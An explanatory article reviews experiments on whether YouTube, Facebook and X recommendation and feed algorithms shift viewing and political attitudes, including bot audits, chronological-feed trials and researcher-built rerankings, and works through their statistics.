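Language models can give bots something closer to a person's preferences. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, following a description of a person's background and politics. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. The moderating effect on YouTube may therefore not extend to other platforms. However, the studies also used different baselines, since Morosini and colleagues compared two feeds and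 the YouTube study compared recommendations with a person's own viewing.

### The missing bot

None of the four bots shows what Dana would have watched without recommendations. Reissman and Gardiner write that some bots "completely ignored" the recommendations, and the control bot did so during the experiment by playing a fixed list of videos. But that list came from a real person who had been using YouTube with recommendations switched on.

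Recommendations may account for much of what the real user watched. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a statement by YouTube's chief product officer that 70% of the videos people watch come through its recommendations. The share may be lower for far-right videos, since Chen and colleagues found that people often reached extremist videos from other sites. Either way, the experiment compares viewing shaped by recommendations and other influences with viewing guided by recommendations alone. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write this as $Y(0) - Y(1)$, where $Y(0)$ is what the real user watched and $Y(1)$ is what someone guided only by recommendations would watch. Earlier, $Y(0)$ stood for the outcome without recommendations, which this comparison doesn't include.

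A simulation can include the missing comparison because researchers know what each simulated user likes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a user choosing from the whole catalogue, with a probability proportional to how much she values each item. If $m_j$ is the value of item $j$ to her, the share of her viewing that goes to topic $q$ would be

$$r_q = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_j}{\sum_{\text{all } j} m_j}.$$

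Suppose the catalogue has 20 far-right videos that Dana values at 2 each and 160 others that she values at 1 each. Without a recommender, far-right videos would make up 40/200, or 20%, of her viewing. If they make up 30% with the recommender, it has amplified them, and if they make up 10%, it has reduced their share. By this measure, the recommender in the simulation reduced extreme viewing on average, which is a reason to think that YouTube might moderate people's viewing even compared with having no recommendations. But the researchers tried only one set of parameters, and they describe the result as similar to an existence proof, which shows only that something can happen.

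On a real platform, researchers have to invent a substitute for the recommender. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter in which some bots chose whom to follow from the site's "Who to Follow" recommendations and others ignored them. The bots that ignored the recommendations used a partly random rule to find accounts, and they ended up with more homogeneous networks. This is another case of a recommender increasing variety, but the result depends on that rule.

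### Tastes formed before and during the recording

The objection to Chen and colleagues' study applies here too, because YouTube may have shaped people's tastes before the recording began. All four bots copy the resulting history, so comparing them can't reveal that earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues write that existing users "have already been biased by the previous policies".

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to clone TikTok accounts by reproducing the network traffic behind their histories, so that TikTok's algorithm treats the copies the same. Researchers can then test what happens when one clone behaves differently, but even copies this exact can't show what the original user would have wanted if she had never joined TikTok.

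Preference shifts during the 120 videos are a bigger problem, because the study's calculation would attribute them to the user even when a recommendation caused them. Suppose the 70th video, which YouTube recommended, changes Dana's tastes, and she starts searching for harsher videos. Her last 60 videos average 0.11 instead of 0.08. The random-sidebar bot has no tastes to change, so it averages 0.04 either way. The gap between Dana and the bot grows from 0.04 to 0.07, and the calculation attributes the increase to Dana, so a recommendation that made her more extreme would make YouTube look *more* moderating.

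This affects the study's finding about bursts of far-right viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at people who had watched several far-right videos among their last six before the split. Earlier research had found that people watch more partisan videos after such a burst, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the person or YouTube's response. In the bot experiment, the gap between users and bots widened as the number of far-right videos in the burst rose from two to four. The researchers conclude that bursts signal a change in the user's preferences, and that YouTube doesn't suddenly start recommending more of these videos.

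The bots are good evidence for the second part of that conclusion, but the first part doesn't explain what changed the user's preferences. A news event could have changed them, or the videos themselves could have, and YouTube may have recommended the first of those videos. Elizabeth Nolan Brown's Reason article *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* quotes one of the researchers, Amir Ghasemian, attributing the later viewing to "a change in user preferences". A critic of YouTube could agree with him and still blame the recommendations for that change.

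### Further than the viewer was going

The experiment does answer the narrower question of whether the recommender by itself pushes a person's viewing beyond where that person was already going. In early 2023, on average, it did not. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, another of the researchers, wrote in a post that Brown also quotes that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do.

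That matters for the charge against YouTube because Tufekci's story began with autoplay, and the up-next bot behaves much like a viewer who leaves autoplay on. If Dana had a far-right history and let YouTube choose her next 60 videos, she would probably see milder ones than if she kept choosing for herself. The finding applies only to YouTube after its 2019 changes. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and say they can't rule out that a slower experiment would have given a different result.

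## What happens when a platform's own feed algorithm is switched on or off?

A platform can pick real users at random and turn off the algorithm that ranks their feeds. This comes closer to a version of Dana without recommendations, which the bot experiment lacked. Researchers can then compare what the two groups think, as well as what they see and click.

### Three months in date order

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of an experiment that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with academic researchers around the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen participants on each platform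 got a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic one.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, reports that time spent on Facebook fell by 21%. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the lost time went to other recommenders.

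The posts they saw changed too. On Facebook, the share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so a larger share came from sources in the middle. Exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. But people also saw more political content, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

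None of this had a detectable effect on the key attitudes Guess and colleagues measured. These included issue polarisation, which is how far Democrats and Republicans disagree on policy, and affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

How much we can learn from this depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, wrote down his predictions before seeing the results. He notes that the standard errors for survey answers were 0.01 SD or more. A standard error measures the random error to expect in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The experiment would therefore very probably have detected an effect of 0.1 SD but could easily have missed one of 0.02 SD, the largest Eckles expected.

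He did find one difference among the participants: those with the chronological feed knew less about the news, by 0.035 SD. The difference was not significant in the paper's main estimates, which weight participants to represent US users more broadly and are less precise as a result.

The null result could also reflect several changes whose effects cancelled out. Suppose the extra untrustworthy posts made people more hostile to the other party by 0.03 SD, while seeing fewer insults and spending less time on Facebook made them less hostile by the same amount. The surveys would show no change. Two related experiments on Facebook each changed only one thing. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Iyer reports that neither had a measurable effect on polarisation.

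### The algorithm changed during the study

Meta changed the algorithmic feed during the three-month experiment, while the chronological feed followed the same rule throughout. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm in that period, which the original paper had not reported. Meta designed these temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation about voter fraud after the election.

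The changes matter most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm look protective. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The rise of more than two-thirds is the same gap measured relative to the algorithmic feed. If the chronological feed contains 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contains 59, and 100 is 69% more than 59.

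Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset, which records how often people viewed links to news sites. They found that the share of those views that went to untrustworthy sites fell by around 24% in the period from 3 November, election day, to March. They concluded that a considerable part of the reported difference could come from the emergency changes.

A rough calculation suggests that even without the changes, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. During the study, the algorithmic feed showed 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a reduction of 41%. If the changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% for the whole study, the usual algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78, a reduction of 22%. But the drop covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Averaged over the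 whole study, it comes to about 13%, which gives the usual algorithm about 68 posts and a reduction of 32%.

These figures are rough because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets that a rating site scores as mixed or worse on factual accuracy. The team that ran the experiment classed any post as untrustworthy if its source had at least two reports against it. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of the algorithm's effect, in which case the true drop would be larger than 24%.

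The two sides disagree about how much this damages the experiment. The original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, which limits how far the findings generalise. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a comparison group that changes partway through also affects the study's validity.

Both groups lived through the same election, and the experiment assigned feeds at random, so it gives a fair estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and the algorithms Facebook ran that autumn. That estimate may not apply to the algorithm Facebook ran in an ordinary month.

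The changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes. If Facebook's usual algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version does not, the gap between the groups would have shrunk, because the comparison group had the emergency version for over half the study. Outsiders can't check this properly because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

This dispute is part of a longer argument about Meta's role. Princeton SPIA says that Meta could reject research questions only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Michael Wagner, an academic whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but judged that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón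 and Lazer, two of the academics involved, reject the charge that Meta controlled the coding of variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

### Two experiments on X

Meta's experiment turned the algorithm off for people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people switch from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In 2023, X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could run their experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stick to one.

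YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. The researchers assigned each person to one of the two feeds at random, for about seven weeks that summer. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into four groups:

- 626 began on the chronological feed and were to stay on it.
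- 580 began on the chronological feed and were to switch the algorithm on.
- 1,918 began on the algorithmic feed and were to stay on it.
- 1,841 began on the algorithmic feed and were to switch it off.

To find out what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other feed. News organisations' share of posts was lower in the algorithmic feed, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%, while political activists' share was higher, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats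 as Republicans.

The table shows what people in each group said at the end.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
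| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved the three political measures about five to seven percentage points in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved none of them by more than about one point.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, partly to avoid picking out whichever answers happened to change. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index only 0.02 SD in the same direction, which was not significant.

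A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by less than 0.01 SD in both experiments. Over seven weeks, the algorithm seems to have influenced opinions about current news without changing which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Feelings about parties may change more slowly, though Gauthier and colleagues note that researchers have shifted affective polarisation by re-ranking people's feeds.

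Most of the effect came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little, but the researchers warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% compared with 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much this could have biased the results and found that it did not explain them.

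### Some people used the other feed

The 0.12 SD is the difference between people assigned to each feed, whether or not they used it (the intention-to-treat effect).

Excluding people who don't stick to their assigned feed would undo the randomisation. Suppose Dana is assigned the algorithmic feed, hates the political posts and goes back to the chronological one after two days. If the researchers drop everyone who reacts like her, the people left in the algorithmic group will be those who liked what they saw, and the algorithm will look more persuasive than it is.

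The cost of keeping Dana in the comparison is that the estimate understates the effect of actually using the feed. About 85% of participants said that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If that was true of both groups, 85% of the people assigned to the algorithm used it, but so did 15% of the people assigned to the chronological feed. The groups differed by 70 percentage points in actual use, not 100. Dividing by that difference gives the effect among compliers, the people who used whichever feed they were given:

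$$\frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{difference in actual use}} = \frac{0.12}{0.85 - 0.15} \approx 0.17 \text{ SD}.$$

The calculation assumes that being assigned a feed affects people's opinions only by changing which feed they use, and that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the researchers ask. It also treats everyone as using a single feed throughout. Someone who switched back after four weeks counts as never having switched, although those four weeks could have affected her.

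The browser extension recorded people's actual setting, and 89% of those who ran it were on their assigned feed. That would make the difference in use between the groups 78 points and the effect about 0.15 SD. Gauthier and colleagues describe their estimates for compliers as very similar to the intention-to-treat estimates, but by this arithmetic the complier estimates would be between a quarter and a half larger, though still small.

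Noncompliance is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The 95% interval for that effect runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, where negative values are shifts in the liberal direction. Dividing the lower end by 0.7 to adjust for noncompliance gives only about −0.04.

The X researchers worked independently, which protected them from company influence, but they had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used. Meta's experiment largely avoided this problem because the company set people's feeds itself.

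### Is the difference between on and off real?

Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but two effects can differ in significance and still be almost the same size, so the difference between them needs its own test.

If switching off exactly undid switching on, the effects would be equal and opposite, and would add up to zero. Gauthier and colleagues ran formal tests of this symmetry, and a rough version is possible from the numbers above. Before rounding, the effects on the index are +0.124 and +0.017 SD, which add up to 0.141. Their P-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023. Because the two experiments involved different people, the standard error of the sum is

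$$\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2} \approx 0.049.$$

The sum is therefore almost three standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.24. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the asymmetry in opinions.

The same calculation gives a different result for engagement with X. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD, and switching it off lowered it by about 0.06 SD. The sum of the two signed effects is about 0.085, with a standard error of 0.065, so they could well be equal in size and opposite in direction.

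Even a real asymmetry in opinions might come from differences between the people who started on each feed. Participants were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay, but they had chosen their original feeds. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. They might respond more to a new feed than other people do.

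Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each set of participants to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't account for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, that might affect both the feed someone picks and how they react to a different one. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

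### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people start following while the algorithm is on. Suppose Dana switches the algorithm on, and it shows her a conservative activist she has never heard of, whom she then follows. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

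There is good evidence for the first part of this story. After the experiment, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. Their chronological feeds also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. Dana's chronological feed would therefore have changed even if she never looked at the algorithmic one again. (Whether following someone shows a change in what she wants is a separate question.)

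The evidence that people kept these accounts after switching off is less direct. People who switched the algorithm off followed about as many conservative activists as those who stayed on it, with a difference of 0.01 SD. This is what we would expect if people rarely unfollow accounts. But the researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The explanation that people keep the accounts therefore combines results from two different groups, one that started using the algorithm and one that stopped.

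It is also unclear whether following new accounts changed people's opinions, or would make the change last. Dana might be persuaded by a few posts about the Trump investigations and keep her new opinion after the feed is switched back, even if she had followed nobody. Finding that opinions changed mainly among people who followed activists wouldn't settle this, because someone who is already becoming more conservative is more likely to follow conservative activists.

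The researchers also seem to have arrived at the explanation after seeing the result. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Their published paper says that the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) goes further than the data can support by saying that these accounts explain it.

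The survey answers offer some support for a lasting effect, whatever its mechanism. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, for example, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%, compared with 33.4% for people who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm may move people to a certain level within weeks, after which they stay there. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the close match could be a coincidence.

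Many people on the chronological feed had probably used an algorithmic one before, since the algorithmic feed is X's default and its predecessor on Twitter dates from 2016. If exposure has lasting effects, these people should already have shown some, which is a difficulty for that idea. One possible answer is that the effects soon go out of date. The Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine were recent news in 2023, and Elon Musk had bought the company only the previous autumn, so earlier exposure might have led people to follow different accounts and form different opinions.

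### Removal is a different test from arrival

Suppose part of an algorithm's effect, $d$, lasts only while the algorithm is running, and another part, $k$, remains after it stops, whether through followed accounts or settled opinions. Switching the algorithm on then changes opinions by $d + k$. Switching it off changes them by $-d$. If both sets of people would respond in the same way, adding the two results leaves only the lasting part:

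$$(d + k) + (-d) = k.$$

On X this sum is the 0.14 SD calculated earlier, so the lasting part would be essentially the whole effect. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off measures $-d$ and cannot be used to estimate $k$.

This limits what anyone can conclude from Meta's null result. Facebook's algorithm could have shifted its users' opinions by 0.1 SD years before the experiment, or not at all. If the shift was lasting, the experiment would have found no effect in either case. In the example of Dana's two Decembers, the people with chronological feeds show what she would think after years with the algorithm and three months without it. To tell whether the algorithm shifted her preferences, we would need to know what she would think if she had never had it.

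Gauthier and colleagues point to studies in which people left a platform. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, whereas switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not. People who deactivate Facebook lose the accounts and pages they followed, so the difference is consistent with those accounts and pages causing some of the effect. But they also lose their friends' posts and gain an hour of free time, which might explain the difference too.

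None of this is evidence that Facebook's algorithm changed its users' opinions. The effect on X may be specific to that platform and period, since X was unusually political and its algorithm favoured conservative posts that summer. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that ranking by engagement could amplify other political views elsewhere. Meta could test how Facebook's algorithm affects new users by giving a random half of them a chronological feed from the day they join and surveying both halves a year later.

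## What happens when researchers set the ranking themselves?

The feed experiments at Meta and on X compared rankings that the companies already offered. Switching between them changes how much political content people see, how hostile it is and who posts it, so an effect is hard to trace to any one of these changes. Researchers who write the ranking themselves can choose what to change, and can test rankings that no company has tried.

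Researchers can set the ranking themselves by building a copy of a platform and inviting people to use it, or by asking people to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds on the real site. When Dana opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear on her screen, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order a few seconds later.

On a copy, researchers control every video and record every choice. But Dana would visit it for a single session, without her subscriptions or her history. With an extension, she keeps her own account and can take part for months. However, the researchers can use only the posts X sends, plus any they insert, and they can't change what she sees in the app on her phone.

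### A copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In the first three, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then about a week later used a site that looked like YouTube. The site played a "seed" video on the issue and then offered four more. Participants picked one, watched at least 30 seconds of it and chose again, up to a total of five videos. Then they answered the questions again.

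The researchers took the videos and the links between them from YouTube but changed the mix of videos offered. Some people got a balanced system, which always offered two videos from each side of the issue. Others got a slanted system, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. For people with liberal or conservative views on the issue, the first video agreed with them. Moderates were randomly assigned a liberal or a conservative first video.

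Traditional persuasion experiments make everyone watch a particular message, including people who would never choose it. Here the researchers randomised only the seed and the recommendations, so the results also reflect what people chose to watch.

The slanted system changed what people watched. Across the three experiments, it raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. It also changed how long some moderates watched. In one experiment, moderates with a liberal seed watched for 7.3 minutes longer when their recommendations were slanted, and in another, moderates with a conservative seed watched for 4.9 minutes less. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

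Attitudes hardly moved. In most comparisons, the two systems produced no detectable difference in opinions on the issue, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The same was true of trust in the media and feelings about the other party.

Both exceptions came from the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made opinions more conservative, by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates with a conservative seed. On a question with five possible answers, one step is worth 0.25, so a shift of 0.03 is like 12% of people moving one step on every question.

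The second experiment covered the same issue and found neither effect, so the effects in the third may be flukes or specific to its participants. But the third experiment was the largest, with 2,715 people in the final analysis compared with 1,679 in the second, so it had the best chance of detecting a small effect. The study's title, which refers to "limited" effects, describes the results more fairly than its abstract, which reports no detectable polarising effect.

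### A difference of half a video

The slanted system was milder than it sounds, because it followed the last video watched. Suppose a liberal participant picks at random. Her first choice is liberal with a probability of 0.75. But if she happens to pick a conservative video, the next slate contains three conservative ones, so the probability that her second choice is liberal is

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

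It falls to about 0.56 for the third choice and 0.53 for the fourth. The average over all four is 0.62, compared with 0.5 under the balanced system. This gap agrees with the 12-point difference that Liu and colleagues say random picking would produce.

Twelve points over four choices is about half a video, and the 6 points for liberals is about a quarter of one. People watched up to five videos in 23 minutes, so the slanted system shifted roughly one or two minutes of viewing from one side to the other.

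This weakens the researchers' defence of such a short experiment. They reviewed a decade of similar studies in the same journal and found that people typically saw the persuasive material for 101 seconds, often with clear effects, so 23 minutes looks long by comparison. But a typical persuasion experiment compares people who see a message with people who don't. In this one, both groups watched videos about the same issue for 23 minutes, and what they watched differed by a minute or two.

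A real recommender also has to work through people's choices, so its small influence on viewing is part of the finding. A single session can't show whether small differences add up when someone uses the system every day for a year.

The experiments could have detected a modest effect. Liu and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. The results for the seed videos support this. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one, and some of these differences were two or three times the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect.

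When recommendations were balanced, the seed made no clear difference. If a video persuades people only when the ranking follows it with similar videos, that is an effect of the ranking. But as with the two experiments on X, a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

### A rabbit hole made to order

None of this tests Tufekci's story, in which each video is more extreme than the last. Liu and colleagues scored the transcripts of their videos and found that YouTube's recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and that extreme videos led to slightly milder ones.

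For the fourth experiment, in May 2024, the researchers therefore chose the order of the videos themselves. They recruited 1,032 people to watch a fixed series about the minimum wage, with no choice of what came next, much like autoplay. In some series, every video was about as extreme as the others. In the rest, the videos became more extreme, as in a "rabbit hole". The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions, though moderates moved modestly towards the side whose videos they had watched.

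This study directly tests escalation, but on a mild subject, the minimum wage. The researchers avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism because persuading people of those views would be unethical. Radicalisation might work differently on those topics, since most people have already heard arguments about the minimum wage but few have heard arguments for white nationalism.

Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also ignored each person's viewing history, and YouTube's system may have been more harmful before 2019. They had trouble finding enough people for such a long task, and they warn that researchers may never be able to detect smaller effects under controlled conditions.

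### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostility people saw rather than which side they heard from. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed their experiment on X. A language model scored every political post in people's feeds for eight things, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight, called hostile posts here.

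For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds loaded with the same delay but were otherwise unchanged.

*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, from Northeastern Global News, quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that they "didn't remove anything". It says that only the order of posts changed, but this is true only of the group with fewer hostile posts. The other group also got posts that X had not selected for them, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds.

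The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American partisans take about three years to grow that much colder towards each other. The final version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference in these effects between the parties.

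Both intervals nearly reach zero, so neither result would be convincing by itself. Together they are more convincing, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. The first group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%, to one or two a day, while the second group's rose by 23%, to about 21. Yet hiding about 15 posts a day seems to have had about as large an effect as adding four. The added posts may have stood out because they came from unfamiliar accounts, or the effects may really differ and the estimates may be too imprecise to show it.

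### Anger in the feed and anger remembered

The extension also placed short surveys among the posts. On a 100-point scale, people shown fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, while those shown more rated themselves about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder. After the experiment, neither group differed significantly from its controls, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects on emotion were probably short-lived.

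However, the later survey asked a different question. According to the study's published data files, participants rated on a five-point scale how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media in the previous week, which was the week of the altered feeds. Someone who had been angrier than usual while scrolling should have said so, even if she had since calmed down. The null result could therefore mean that people forgot how they had felt, or that the scale was too coarse, so it is weak evidence of how long the anger lasted.

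The change in warmth towards the other party lasted at least until the next day. Nobody measured it after that.

The first version of the study reported no significant effect on how much people used X. The final version found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on the site and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. They also liked or shared a slightly larger proportion of the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog. A company that earns money from attention would therefore have some reason not to move hostile posts down the feed.

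### Five rankings for six months

The largest of these experiments ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at the same time for 9,386 people. They tested five new ranking algorithms, three chosen from a contest with the help of academic judges and two of their own. Several promote "bridging" posts, which are meant to help opposing groups understand each other.

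The table gives each ranking's effect on affective polarisation compared with the platforms' usual feeds. Negative numbers mean less polarisation, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
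| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied leanings | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
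| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to combine the rankings, and the combined effect is their main result. All five estimates are negative, which they find encouraging, but they compared every ranking with the same control group of 2,729 people. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised than it otherwise would have, all five rankings would look effective, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments.

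The polarisation index combines questions about how warmly people feel towards each party with questions about how comfortable they are having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankings narrowed it by about 1.5 degrees. Taken alone, that change is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers describe this change as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures warmth towards the other party. The change here is in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which can also narrow because people cool towards their own. That cooling seems to account for about half of the change, although neither half is significant separately. Warmth towards the other party may therefore have risen by less than one degree.

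### Who was left at the end

The study lost people at every stage:

- 17,095 people installed the extension.
- 9,386 of them completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week.
- 5,700 people answered the survey before the election in November.
- 3,739 people answered the final survey in January.

The first loss of participants was the largest, but it can't have biased the comparison between groups. The researchers left everyone's feed in its usual order for at least two weeks after sign-up, so people who quit in the first week did so before any ranking changed. The loss does limit whom the results describe, because Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who would keep the software on their computers.

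The later dropouts are more worrying because by then the groups had different feeds. Suppose Dana's new feed keeps showing posts by people she disagrees with. She grows more hostile to them, gets annoyed and uninstalls the extension. Her hostility never appears in the final survey, so the new ranking looks more successful than it is.

Stray and colleagues checked for this. About 53% of people answered at least one later survey, and the figure was almost identical with and without a new ranking. Characteristics such as education and initial polarisation predicted who would answer about as well in one group as in the other. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out Dana's case, because nobody knows how the opinions of the people who left were changing.

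The losses also reduce the sample behind the polarisation result from the headline figure of 9,386 people to about 5,000. The analysis measures how each person's answers changed, so it cannot use anyone who answered only the first survey.

### Three results out of ten

Before the experiment, the researchers listed ten main outcomes. Only three changed significantly: polarisation, people's experience of the sites and the time they spent there. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for political violence were among the seven that didn't.

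Testing many outcomes produces false alarms. If the rankings had no effect on anything and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If the rankings had no effect, the chance of three or more such results would be only about 1%. So the rankings probably had some effect, but we can't tell from this which of the three results are real.

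The strongest result is unwelcome, since people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The P-value for polarisation is roughly 0.02, which would fail the 0.005 threshold that a strict correction for ten tests would require. But the researchers designed four of the five rankings specifically to reduce polarisation, so they didn't pick polarisation out of ten equally likely candidates after seeing the data.

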